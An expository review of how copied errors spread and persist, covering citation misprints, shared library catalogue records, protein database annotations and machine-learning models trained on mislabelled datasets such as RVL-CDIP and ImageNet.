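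A physicist who had studied citation statistics thought that 20 percent might be too low and put the share of authors who read the original at 50 percent. *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a US Office of Research Integrity newsletter item summarising a report in *Nature*, includes this estimate but gives neither the physicist's name nor a calculation. Simkin and Roychowdhury asked critics in general to support alternative explanations with data, and their own upper limit of 34 percent would rule out 50. That limit is probably too low, since it doesn't allow for database errors or for authors who repeat themselves. For famous papers, a share between 20 and 40 percent fits the evidence best. Even the physicist's estimate would mean that authors copied half of their references.

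### Other evidence of copied references

Some researchers have measured copying without a model, by following one known mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a 1983 study by Robert Broadus, which traced a paper title misquoted in a well-known book. Broadus found 148 later papers that cited both the book and the paper, and 34 of them (23 percent) repeated the wrong title. This figure is best read as a minimum, because an author who copied a correct reference from another paper would leave no trace.

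In another case, from 1995, H. L. Hoerman and C. E. Nowicke studied a passage by the philosopher Ortega that two sociologists had quoted with three distortions, changing its meaning. Seven later papers cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. Seven papers are a very small sample, and authors may copy quotations more often than page numbers. But the case shows that people also copy errors that change meaning, which resemble wrong captions more than misprinted page numbers do.

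Goldberg, Anthony and Evans (2014), in *Modelling Citation Networks*, reached a figure like Simkin and Roychowdhury's without using misprints. They used some 27,000 papers in theoretical particle physics from 1992 to 2002 to study why a few papers get most of the citations, and why the spread in citations between popular and unpopular papers stays about the same from year to year. A model in which authors chose papers mainly by popularity didn't reproduce the spread. A better model had authors find a few core papers themselves, then add each reference in those papers to their own list with a probability of 20 percent. A typical paper in this model has 12 references, about four of them to core papers. Depending on the calculation, 70 to 80 percent of all references in the model come from other papers' lists.

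This independently supports the idea that most citations begin in someone else's reference list. It doesn't replicate the claim that authors fail to check, because the model would look the same if authors found papers through a list, then read them closely and typed the references from the title pages.

All the misprint data are more than twenty years old, and authors now compile references differently. Many use software that imports references from a database, so they have fewer chances to mistype a page number. Publishers check references too, and Redner reports that the *Physical Review* journals had significantly reduced their errors by cross-checking the references in submitted manuscripts. Misprints have probably become rarer as a result, but authors who import a reference are still copying it, and if the database entry is wrong, they will all have the same error. Under the 2002 definition,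 many of these authors would count as readers, because they consulted a trusted source. References that chatbots invent are a different problem, since there is no original to compare them with.

### Typing errors in library catalogues

In copy cataloguing, libraries import records that others have contributed to a shared database. The largest such database is WorldCat, which belongs to the library cooperative OCLC. Each library then has its own copy of the record, which its staff can edit.

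Libraries differ in how carefully they check imported records. Some check little or nothing. Others trust records from the Library of Congress and look more closely at the rest, although the Library of Congress makes typing errors too. In *The Effectiveness of Copy Cataloging at Eliminating Typographical Errors* (2004), Beall and Kafadar set out to measure how many errors libraries catch in imported records.

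Beall and Kafadar started from a list of more than a thousand misspellings that the librarian Terry Ballard had compiled from library catalogues and sorted into five groups by how likely a library's catalogue is to contain them. They drew 20 at random from each group, 100 in all, such as "Phillipines", "managment" and "toliet". For each one, they searched WorldCat for a record that contained it and that at least ten libraries held.

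For each record, they chose five of those libraries by starting at a random point in the list and moving down it in equal steps. They looked up the book in each library's own online catalogue to see whether the misspelling was still there. If a library had obtained its record from another source, they replaced that library with the next one on the list, so that they counted only libraries that had imported the faulty record. Where possible, they confirmed the import by comparing OCLC numbers.

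Of the 500 local records, 179 (35.8 percent) had the correct spelling and 321 still had the error. The published margin of error puts the share of records with the error between 60.0 and 68.4 percent. This range is slightly too narrow because it treats the 500 records as independent, when each error appears in five of them. Allowing for this widens the range to about 59 to 70 percent.

Some errors were much harder to catch than others. All five libraries had corrected the error in only two of the 100 cases, and none had corrected it in 23. If every library had the same chance of catching every error, about 11 errors would have gone uncorrected in all five. Libraries corrected misspellings from the three most common groups 40 percent of the time, and those from the two rarest groups only about 30 percent of the time.

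Beall and Kafadar also list the part of the record in which each error occurred. They don't compare these parts, but adding up their figures gives the following result:

| Part of the record | Errors | Local records | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 41 | 205 | 28% |
| Subject headings | 30 | 150 | 43% |
| Names and similar headings | 19 | 95 | 45% |
| Notes, publisher and other parts | 10 | 50 | 30% |

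This is surprising, because the title is the easiest part to compare with the book. The likely explanation is that libraries check names and subjects against official lists, often with software, and a misspelt heading doesn't match anything on the list, whereas titles have no such list. The groups are small and contain different words, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that many corrections came from comparing the record with a list rather than with the book.

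Checking against an official list catches headings that don't exist, but not valid headings assigned to the wrong book. *The creation and persistence of misinformation in shared library catalogs* (Bade, 2002) deals with errors of this second kind, which arise when a cataloguer doesn't know the language or subject of a book. They should persist more easily than typing errors. Anyone can see that "Phillipines" is wrong without looking at the book, but to see that a record gives the wrong subject for a book in Mongolian, a librarian needs the book, some Mongolian and perhaps some knowledge of the field. Libraries use copy cataloguing partly to avoid needing all of these.

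This argument is plausible, but no measurement supports it. Beall and Kafadar tested only English misspellings, and they suggested that others compare these with errors in subjects and choice of headings. If the argument is right, their figure of 64 percent is too low for the errors that machines typically make. Language models seldom misspell words, but they do assign valid headings and numbers to the wrong books.

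Libraries may also have become better at this since 2004. In *Assessing Bibliographic Inaccuracy as a Contributing Factor for Unintended Loss*, Levenson, Amato and colleagues used a survey of interlibrary loans to see how often a library's record failed to match the book on its shelf. They were concerned that libraries which share the task of keeping printed books might discard a last copy because of a faulty record. They found few inaccuracies, and these rarely prevented staff from confirming that the library owned the book. This suggests that serious errors are uncommon, but it doesn't show how long an error lasts once many libraries have copied the record.

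### Why corrections stay local

Every error in Beall and Kafadar's sample was still in WorldCat when they looked. Yet for 77 of the 100 errors, at least one of the five libraries had the correct spelling in its own catalogue. In most of these cases somebody had presumably fixed the library's copy but left the shared record wrong for the next library to import. Beall and Kafadar quote Bade, who described the situation as "See no evil, fix no evil" and complained that each institution edits bad records by its own standards. Bade wanted librarians to report the errors they find. Beall and Kafadar thought OCLC should make reporting easier and give libraries more incentive to correct the shared record.

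Money is part of the problem. A library that fixes its own copy of a record helps its readers, but fixing the shared record mostly helps other libraries. According to Lincicum's 2003 review of Bade's essay, American academic libraries adopted shared cataloguing largely to cut costs, without much regard for its effect on the quality of their records.

Later changes to a WorldCat record also don't reliably reach the libraries that have already copied it. Beall and Kafadar found that in some cases the misspelling was in a part of the WorldCat record that had been added later. Most of the local catalogues they then examined lacked this part, because the libraries had imported the record before the addition and never updated it. These libraries avoided the error, but they would have missed a later correction in the same way. Beall and Kafadar replaced such records in their sample and don't say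 how many there were, so this is evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is.

The sample is also biased, because it includes only errors that no librarian had yet corrected in WorldCat. These may be harder to notice than the average typing error, in which case libraries catch more than 35.8 percent of errors overall.

### What the percentages measure

The citation and catalogue figures can't be meaningfully averaged, and neither confirms the other. Simkin and Roychowdhury's 70 to 90 percent is the estimated share of copied references among all references to a paper, most of which are correct. In their model, everyone who copies a misprinted reference repeats the misprint. An author who corrected it would normally have had to consult a trusted source, and so would count as a reader.

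Beall and Kafadar knew from the start that the libraries had copied the records and that every record contained an error. They found that 64.2 percent of the errors remained, but that isn't the share of libraries that failed to check. A cataloguer could have compared a record with the book and overlooked a missing letter, and a library's software could have replaced a misspelt heading automatically without anyone looking at the record.

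## What happened when protein databases were annotated from their own earlier entries?

Wrong annotations became much more common. In 37 well-studied enzyme families, almost every sequence submitted to a major public database in 1993 had the correct function listed. By 2005, about 40 percent of new submissions listed a wrong function, and most of the errors remained when researchers checked again later. Swiss-Prot, a database that experts curate by hand, had far fewer errors in the same families.

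Protein annotation software copies an annotation from one protein to a different one, so the result can be wrong even if the original was right. A library that imports a catalogue record, by contrast, uses it for another copy of the same book.

### How software gives a protein its function

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters called its sequence. Machines read sequences quickly, but finding out what a protein does takes laboratory work, and nobody has tested most of the proteins in the databases. Software therefore predicts what an untested protein does from the recorded functions of proteins with similar sequences. Such proteins usually do similar things because they tend to share an ancestor.

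*Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2005) divides the process into two steps. The software first searches the database for sequences that resemble the new one, often with a program called BLAST. It then chooses one or more of them and copies their annotation. The simplest rule is to copy from the most similar sequence, the "best hit".

When software copies an annotation from a similar protein, the result can be wrong because the two proteins do different things or because the original annotation was already wrong. Once the new entry joins the database, software can copy from it too, so a mistake can pass along a chain of proteins that nobody has tested.

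The best-hit rule worked very well in a favourable test. The same paper took about 28,000 enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions), ignored each one's label in turn and gave it the label of its best hit. Only 126 of the new labels, or 0.45 percent, differed from the old ones. But the test left out rare kinds of enzyme, so there was nearly always a suitable protein to copy from. The new labels were also checked only against the existing ones, so copying a wrong label shared by similar proteins would have counted as correct.

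Protein databases are probably the longest-running case of machine annotations being used to produce later ones. In 1998 Doerks and colleagues warned that software robots could introduce and spread wrong annotations, although nothing else could handle the volume of data. Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) quote this warning in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* and think that annotations are often copied from entries that were themselves computer-generated. In 2017 only about 7,000 of the 214,000 enzyme annotations in UniProt, the most widely used protein database, came from experiments. UniProt now has more than 250 million sequences, and less than 0.3 percent of them are in Swiss-Prot, its hand-curated part, according to *Protein functional site annotation using local structure embeddings*.

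### Error rates in 37 enzyme families

To measure errors in a protein database, researchers need proteins whose function they can establish independently. In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) chose 37 enzyme families for which experiments had shown which amino acids the reaction depends on. Members of a family carry out the same reaction. The families belong to six superfamilies, which are larger groups of related enzymes that carry out different reactions.

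The researchers checked 7,255 annotated sequences from four databases: Swiss-Prot; GenBank NR and TrEMBL, where software writes most annotations; and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways that draws on other databases. They counted an annotation as wrong if the sequence failed any of four tests. The sequence had to resemble the right superfamily, then the right family, then contain the amino acids that the reaction requires, and finally score above a threshold set for that family.

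The table gives the average share of wrong annotations for three of the superfamilies:

| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |

The worst superfamily, haloacid dehalogenase, had an average error rate above 60 percent. Error rates also differed widely between families within a superfamily. Among enolase sequences in GenBank NR, none of the "fuconate dehydratase" labels were wrong, but 90 percent of the "mandelate racemase" labels were. Ten of the 37 families had an error rate above 80 percent in at least one database.

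Swiss-Prot's average error rate was zero or very nearly zero for four of the six superfamilies, though it was quite high for a few families. Hand curation probably explains much of the difference, but Swiss-Prot also contains disproportionately many well-studied proteins, which are easier to annotate correctly.

The checks seem reliable. During the study, other laboratories tested 27 of the proteins, and Schnoes and colleagues had classified 26 of them correctly. A more lenient threshold lowered the error rates somewhat, but most of the flagged sequences still failed.

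These rates describe the six superfamilies, not protein databases as a whole. Proteins in these superfamilies have similar sequences but carry out different reactions, which probably makes them harder to annotate than many other proteins. Schnoes and colleagues expected other superfamilies of this kind to have similar problems, but couldn't say how common errors were in proteins outside them.

About 85 percent of the errors in GenBank NR were overpredictions, meaning annotations that were more specific than the evidence allowed. Captioning a picture "lighthouse" is a similar mistake if it shows only a tall white tower. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* notes that most overpredictions gave the right general function and were wrong only about the family or superfamily. Such an annotation might still help a biologist who wants to know roughly what a protein does, but it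 would mislead one who needs to know the exact reaction.

### Did copying cause the increase?

Schnoes and colleagues sorted the GenBank NR sequences by year of submission. Between 1993 and 2005, the number of wrong annotations rose, and their share of each year's submissions grew from essentially zero to about 40 percent.

Copying is a likely cause, but the trend alone doesn't prove it. Genome projects may also have brought in more proteins from little-studied species, which are harder to annotate even from a perfect database. The researchers therefore mapped similar sequences and tracked the map year by year. After a single protein was given a wrong annotation, similar proteins with the same wrong annotation often appeared in later years. In one case, a sequence labelled "mandelate racemase" had all the features of a fuconate dehydratase, and 11 other very similar sequences had the same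 wrong label. One of the 12 may have been the source for the others, or the same software may have made the same mistake each time. The records don't show where each annotation came from, so the researchers couldn't tell how many errors were copies.

Annotations can also lose a qualification when copied. Pfam, a database of protein building blocks called domains, uses the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for domains that occur in many different enzymes. Some entries in GenBank NR, TrEMBL and KEGG had this name as the protein's function, without the word "domain" or any mention of Pfam. A reader would think the protein carried out both reactions, but no enzyme in the superfamily does. Schnoes and colleagues left these entries out of their error rates because their tests didn't cover them.

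When the researchers later checked a random sample of 111 wrong annotations from GenBank NR, 107 (96 percent) were unchanged. Three had been corrected, and one no longer had any function attached. The paper doesn't say how much time had passed. One reason errors persist is that GenBank is an archive of what scientists submitted, and only the submitter can change an entry.

### Measuring errors by adding more

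Schnoes and colleagues could check each annotation because they had chosen families with plenty of experimental evidence. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, wanted an error rate for a whole database without knowing which entries were wrong. They added errors at known rates, measured the effect, and used it to estimate the original error rate.

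The study used annotations from the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. Human curators had approved each annotation and marked it with an evidence code, a short tag for the kind of evidence behind it. The code ISS, for example, means the curator relied on similarity to another sequence.

For each of 59,251 sequences, Jones and colleagues searched for similar sequences and measured how well the annotations agreed. If a similar sequence has four GO terms and the original has three of them, the precision is 75 percent. For each original sequence, they kept the match with the highest precision.

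Two annotations can disagree because one is wrong or because the proteins really do different things. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced a random 2 percent of the terms with errors and measured the precision again, then did the same for 4 percent, 6 percent and so on up to 40 percent, with 100 repetitions each time. Precision fell in a nearly straight line. They then estimated how high it would be if the database had no errors at all, and read off the error rate that would explain the gap:

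error rate = (precision without errors − actual precision) / slope of the line

The result depends on what the precision would be without errors, which nobody can observe, so it was estimated in two ways. One method assumed that any two sequences sharing at least one term would agree completely if there were no errors. The other used the precision among UniProt's own annotations, assuming these had no errors.

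| Evidence for the annotation | Actual precision | Precision without errors | Slope | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to another sequence (ISS) | 0.305 | 0.442–0.443 | 0.282 | 49% |
| All other kinds | 0.758 | 0.851–0.882 | 0.706 | 13–18% |

An estimated 28 to 30 percent of all the annotations were wrong. Those based on similarity were about three times as likely to be wrong as the others, even though a curator had approved them. Jones and colleagues advised curators not to copy from an annotation that was itself based on similarity, or at least to trace the chain back to other evidence.

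The difference between the two groups is more convincing than the exact rates. Both estimates of error-free precision rest on assumptions that the researchers call gross simplifications, and a stricter definition of "similar" gave higher error rates. The artificial errors were random and never matched anything. Real errors that had spread to several similar proteins would match each other, so the method could miss some of them. It also couldn't separate copied mistakes from new ones, because the database didn't record which annotation each curator had relied on.

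Jones and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Artamonova and colleagues that put the error rate in Swiss-Prot at 33 to 43 percent. That study covered five types of annotation, while Schnoes and colleagues, who found error rates near zero, checked only the function of well-studied enzymes. Both results can be correct, because a database can describe an enzyme's reaction accurately and still contain errors in other annotations.

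### Why chains of copying can make a database worse

In 2002 a group of statisticians and biologists built a mathematical model of how annotation errors spread through a protein database. They called the process percolation because errors seep from entry to entry. The model treats annotation as probabilistic and follows a database as it grows by copying annotations from similar sequences. According to Benjamin Audit, who helped build the model, it shows that spreading errors systematically degrade the database. In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (2005), Gilks, Audit and colleagues extended the model to databases with several levels of quality.

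A short calculation, much simpler than a model of a whole database, shows how this can happen. Suppose that a laboratory has tested the first protein in a chain, and that each later protein gets its annotation from the one before. Suppose also that each step has a 5 percent chance of turning a right annotation into a wrong one, and that wrong annotations never become right again. After n steps, the chance that the annotation is wrong is:

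1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each step introduced errors into 5 percent of the annotations that were still correct, and nobody fixed them, 5 percent would be wrong after one step, 23 percent after five and 40 percent after ten. The 5 percent rate is invented, but longer chains are less reliable whenever each step adds some errors and nobody corrects them.

If software copied only from tested proteins, every chain would have one step, but that step would be riskier because the nearest tested protein is often a distant relative. In *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) compared 10.6 million bacterial enzyme records with about 11,400 proteins whose function experiments had confirmed. For 19 percent of the records, or about two million, the closest tested protein with the same function shared less than 35 percent of its sequence.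 There is little evidence that these annotations are right, though this doesn't prove them wrong.

Kunin and Ouzounis (2005), in *Clustering the annotation space of proteins*, cite an analysis suggesting that annotation errors may spread exponentially as databases grow. In a database that keeps doubling, the number of errors would grow exponentially even at a constant error rate.

Pop and colleagues think the warnings of the 1990s may look overstated in hindsight. Biologists have made many discoveries with these databases, and the overall harm from errors seems limited. They suggest that errors may cancel out or disappear in the mass of data, and that careful analysis and follow-up experiments catch others. But such experiments use scarce research money, and few people have tried to measure the errors systematically, so some of the harm may have gone unnoticed. Errors also cancel out only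 if they are random, and overprediction is at least partly systematic.

### The "Putaitve" proteins

Biologists call a protein's function "putative" if they suspect it but haven't confirmed it. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein records with the word misspelled as "Putaitve". The repeated misspelling is a sign of copying. Sixty-two of the records fell into eight groups of similar proteins, which suggests that software had copied the description from one protein to the next.

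Six of the eight groups came from a single genome project, so some of the spread may have happened in one batch, with a single faulty description copied into many records. The case shows that software copies text without checking it, but it is weaker evidence that errors were copied from record to record over many years.

The misspelling has also been hard to remove. By 2022 many of the early records had the right spelling, but Goudey and colleagues still found "Putaitve" in 83 records in GenBank and 46 in RefSeq, a selection of higher-quality records whose maintainers can correct them. We can't calculate a persistence rate from these figures, because RefSeq takes its sequences from GenBank and the same protein can appear in both. It is also unclear which databases the original 99 came from.

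Promponas and colleagues also traced an error that, unlike a misspelling, changes the meaning of an annotation. In May 2010 a database released an entry for a fungal protein that seemed to combine part of the nuclear pore, the gateway into a cell's nucleus, with an enzyme called aconitase. The combination was probably an artefact of piecing the genome together from short fragments. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four nuclear pore proteins from other fungi entered the databases with descriptions that called them aconitases, although they don't resemble that enzyme. The annotator, whether a person or a program, had apparently matched them to the pore half of the 2010 entry and copied the name of the other half.

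Pop and colleagues describe a set of enzymes that were labeled with the wrong function in the 1990s because someone misinterpreted the function of a related enzyme. Databases and scientific papers repeated the mistake for more than 20 years.

### Do corrections reach the copies?

A correction to a source record should also reach every annotation copied from it. Within one family of databases, corrections often do reach records generated directly from the source, such as a protein entry made from a DNA entry. Annotations copied because two sequences are similar usually aren't linked to their source, and the database can update them only if it has recorded where they came from.

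Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records in GenBank to see how often the source of an annotation was recorded. About 89 million of them, or 73 percent, had structured provenance, meaning a source in a form that software can read. In 10 percent of these, about 9 million records, the annotation remained even though the database had removed its source or merged it with another record.

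The researchers regard the 10 percent as a lower bound on the share of records that missed a correction, because they counted only records whose source had disappeared. If a curator had changed a source's function from "mandelate racemase" to "fuconate dehydratase" without deleting the source, copies with the old label would not have been counted. Many records also listed a source but not the version used, so the researchers couldn't tell whether that version was still current. The other 34 million records had no structured provenance to check.

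However, the share of wrong annotations could be below 10 percent, because databases also remove records that duplicate others, and an annotation copied from a duplicate can be correct. The audit found millions of annotations that remain after their sources were removed, but it did not measure how many of them are wrong.

### Do newer predictors repeat the errors?

Many newer programs are machine-learning models trained on large numbers of annotated sequences. They predict a protein's function from patterns in its sequence, rather than copying the annotation of a single similar protein. Their output is usually an EC number, a four-part code in which each part describes the enzyme's reaction more precisely than the one before.

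de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked the predictions of one such model, DeepECTransformer, for 453 proteins of the bacterium *E. coli* that its developers had treated as having no known function. They compared each prediction with the published literature and several databases:

| Verdict | Predictions |
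|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the evidence | 245 (54%) |
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 (30%) |
| Uncertain | 42 (9%) |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 (6%) |
| Correct and new to UniProt | 3 (1%) |

Little-known proteins are hard to annotate, so the model would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. But some of its successes were not really predictions, because UniProt already listed the same EC number for 121 of the proteins. Of these annotations, 87 percent were in the version that the developers took their training data from.

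Some of the mistakes resemble the overpredictions of 2009. The model correctly placed a protein called YciO in the same superfamily as TsaC, but wrongly gave it TsaC's function, which is to help make a chemical modification found in the RNA of all living things. In a test tube, YciO carries out the reaction about 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC, and experiments in living cells show that it can't replace TsaC.

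The model also made a new kind of mistake, wrongly giving the same EC number to several proteins in 126 cases. For example, it labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, although none resembles one and experiments have confirmed a different function for eight. Copying from the best hit would be unlikely to produce this error, since there was no similar histidine kinase to copy from. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the model can't extract useful information from a sequence, it assigns labels that are common in its training data.

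None of this shows that the model learned its mistakes from wrong database entries. It could have confused YciO with TsaC even if every training label had been right. Researchers would have to compare a model's mistakes with known errors in its training data to settle the question.

*Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* comes closer to such a test. It uses the enzyme class EC 1.1.3.15. The biologists Rembeza and Engqvist had tested 122 representative proteins from this class in the laboratory and concluded that at least 78 percent of the class had the wrong label in the enzyme database BRENDA. The developers of HiFi-NN, another machine-learning predictor, ran it on the sequences in this class. It left the expected label off 86 percent of those in the database's 2017 version and 90 percent of those in the 2019 version.

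A predictor therefore doesn't have to repeat a known error. The result is less clear evidence of accuracy, because a high rejection rate doesn't show that HiFi-NN rejected the right sequences. The developers also note that its replacement labels may be wrong.

The usual way of testing predictors could hide copied errors, because developers often take the training labels and the test labels from the same databases. If both contain the same systematic error, a model that has learned it will score better than one that gives the right answer. *GAC-BiT-CNN* presents a predictor for enzymes called methyltransferases. Only 5.7 percent of the methyltransferases in its training and test data came from Swiss-Prot, and the paper warns that systematic errors could lead a model to partly reproduce the software that wrote the labels. The developers also tested the model on a separate set of curated methyltransferases,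 which reduces the problem as long as the curators didn't rely on the same copied annotations.

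## What does a model learn from wrong labels?

A model mainly learns errors that follow a pattern, such as a "lighthouse" label on every water tower, but large models can also memorise isolated mistakes.

The protein studies did not settle whether predictors learn the errors in their training labels. An audit of scanned documents comes much closer to an answer. Models also repeat errors in caption experiments, but training on machine captions full of mistakes often improves a model overall.

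### How many random errors are too many?

Suppose there are K possible labels, and a share e of the items in each class get a wrong one, spread evenly over the other K − 1 labels. Among the items that really belong to a class, the shares are:

correct label: 1 − e

each wrong label: e/(K − 1)

The correct label stays the most common as long as 1 − e is greater than e/(K − 1), which simplifies to:

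e < (K − 1)/K

If each kind of item has ten possible labels and 40 percent of its labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly, the correct label appears on 60 percent of the items and each wrong label on only about 4.4 percent. A model that always gives the most common label for each kind of item would make no mistakes. The correct label remains the most common until the error rate reaches 90 percent with ten possible labels, or 50 percent with two.

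The model needs enough examples for this to work. If an archive has a single photograph of a grain elevator and its label is wrong, there are no correct labels to outweigh it. The result also depends on how the model chooses its answers. Text generators often pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a model that picked labels this way would reproduce the 40 percent error rate.

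If all the errors go to one wrong label, the limit is 50 percent however many labels there are. This limit also applies separately to every group of items the model can tell apart. Suppose a tenth of an archive's water towers are white and all of these are labelled "lighthouse", while the rest are labelled correctly. Only 10 percent of the water towers are mislabelled, but a model that can recognise white towers will learn to call them lighthouses. More data with the same systematic error would only make the model more certain.

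### Can a model memorise a single error?

Large neural networks can also learn exceptions, including wrong labels that fit no pattern. In *Captured by Captions*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) tested this by training CLIP, an image-text matching model, on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. They took 5,000 of the photographs and shuffled the captions among 500 of them.

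The memorisation score compares two models, one trained on a picture with its caption and one trained without that pair. It is the difference in how closely the two models match the picture to the caption. The score averaged 0.586 for the shuffled captions and 0.440 for the correct ones. A correct caption needs less memorising because the model can partly infer it from other pictures.

Memorised errors did some harm. When Wang and colleagues removed up to 100 of the most memorised pairs and retrained the model, it did better on a separate image-recognition test. But after they removed somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs, the model did worse than if they had removed pairs at random. They think the first pairs they removed were mostly mistakes, and the later ones were unusual pictures with accurate captions, which are useful for training.

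When a model memorises a wrong label, the error probably affects mainly how it labels that one picture. A model that has memorised the caption "lighthouse" for a picture of a water tower could still recognise other water towers. But if the archive later used that model to re-caption its collection, the picture could get the same wrong caption again.

### What did models learn from a mislabelled archive?

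RVL-CDIP is a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. Researchers use it to train and test software that sorts documents. The pages come from a much larger archive that became public through lawsuits against US tobacco companies. Nobody documented who assigned the labels, but Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, think it was probably staff at the library that hosted the documents. The labeling errors are therefore probably human, but they are still a good test of what models learn from an archive's mistakes.

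The audit took about two years. Seven undergraduate volunteers checked every page against criteria that Larson and Leach wrote because the dataset came without any. About 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong. Roughly half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the 16 categories, and most of the others clearly belonged in a different one. The errors also tended to go in one direction. Of the "letters" that got a new label, 84 percent were really memos.

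The archive contains placeholder pages that say only that an image isn't available online. The words "image not available" appear on 494 pages in the dataset, and 375 of them are wrongly labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one labeled all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements. Eleven of those test pages had other labels, so the classifiers had learned the most common label and ignored the exceptions, as expected.

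For a broader test, the researchers took the 1,166 test pages to which the audit had given a new category. They compared LayoutLMv3, a neural network that uses the text, the layout and the page image, with a much simpler classifier that only weighs the words on the page. Both had learned from the original labels:

| Model | Gave the old label | Gave the corrected label | Gave another label |
|---|---|---|---|
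| LayoutLMv3 | 75.8% | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| Word-based classifier | 56.8% | 34.6% | 8.6% |

These results are worse than the label counts would suggest. By a rough calculation from the audit's figures, only about one in eight real memos had the label "letter", so models that had learned a single rule for all memos would have labelled nearly all of them as memos. The models must have learned some feature that distinguished many of the mislabelled pages from the other memos.

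One likely clue from the audit is the identification code from the lawsuits, which is stamped on most pages and reflects where the page was in the original archive. A classifier given only features of these codes was right 69 percent of the time. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image-based models lost 12 to 18 points of accuracy on pages where the audit had found no single correct label, but only 2 to 4 points on the rest. The models had partly learned to predict the archive's label from the stamp.

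Nearly half of the 1,166 pages also had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, such as the same form filled in differently. A model could have remembered the other page's label. The 75.8 percent therefore probably reflects both general rules and memorised pages, and it could be lower in a dataset with fewer duplicates.

Some of the old labels may be defensible too. Larson and Leach admit that the line between letters and memos is often unclear, and another auditor might have drawn it elsewhere. But the models clearly learned the archive's labeling patterns, whether or not all of them were mistakes.

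### Why didn't the usual test reveal this?

RVL-CDIP's test labels have the same kinds of errors as its training labels, so a model that calls a memo a "letter" is marked correct if the test label is also "letter". The same can happen with protein predictors.

On the original test labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8 percent and the simpler word-based classifier 88.9 percent. When the researchers corrected the test labels and dropped the pages with no clear answer, LayoutLMv3 fell to 94.6 percent while the word-based classifier rose to 91.2. LayoutLMv3's lead shrank from 5.9 to 3.4 points, so part of it had come from reproducing labeling errors.

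Larson and Leach then retrained the models on corrected labels and tested them on 1,002 pages from other sources. LayoutLMv3's accuracy on these pages rose from 83.7 to 97.2 percent, and the models that use only the page image gained 10 to 16 points. On the archive's own test pages, correcting the labels had improved those models by no more than about 4 points, so the wrong labels had done far more damage than the usual test suggested. Nearly all of LayoutLMv3's gain was on handwritten pages, though, so the improvement depends heavily on which documents a user has.

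Larger models also reproduced more errors in an earlier study of the ImageNet picture collection. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) compared 34 trained models on ImageNet pictures whose labels people had corrected. The models that did best on the old labels did worst on the corrected ones. If mislabelled pictures had been somewhat more common in the test set, the small network ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A larger model's better score on uncorrected labels can therefore be misleading, although the larger model isn't always worse.

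### Did ImageNet's errors spread to other test sets?

Northcutt and colleagues found errors in at least 6 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures usually used for testing. They checked only labels that software had flagged as suspicious, so they expected to miss some errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of about 12 percent, based on a check of the whole set by trained annotators. About 8 percent of the pictures should have had a different label, and nearly 4 percent didn't fit any ImageNet label.

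Models trained on ImageNet seem to have learned some of these mistakes. On pictures that show one kind of object and were originally labelled correctly, the ImageNet-trained model EVA-02 was right 97 percent of the time and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 81 percent. On those that were originally mislabelled, EVA-02 was right 36 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 46 percent. The mislabelled pictures are probably harder, which would explain why both models did badly on them but wouldn't easily explain why GPT-5.4 did better than EVA-02. However, the annotators saw suggestions from language models in a later round, which may have helped GPT-5.4 a little.

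Other researchers have used ImageNet's categories to build new test sets. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six of these without re-annotating them. They ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a model that matches images with text, because they tend to make different mistakes. They kept only the pictures that both models labeled the same way, and counted how often the shared label differed from the test set's. For comparison, they did the same on the re-annotated ImageNet pictures, using only the classes shared with the new test set.

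| Test set | Kind of pictures | Disagreement on ImageNet | Disagreement on the test set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, collected much as before | 4.74% | 11.15% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that an earlier model got wrong | 2.57% | 14.80% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | art, toys and other renditions | 2.97% | 4.99% | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2.8 |
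| ObjectNet | objects in unusual positions and settings | 5.30% | 8.96% | 1.7 |
| CounterAnimal | animals against usual and unusual backgrounds | 1.95% | 4.76% | 2.4 |

The two models sometimes share a mistake, and the ImageNet column shows how often. Any extra disagreement with the labels on the new test set should then come from wrong labels. For ImageNet-V2, the models agreed on 6,801 pictures, and the extra 6.41 percentage points correspond to about 436 wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues consider this a lower bound and conclude that the derived test sets "inherit and amplify" ImageNet's errors.

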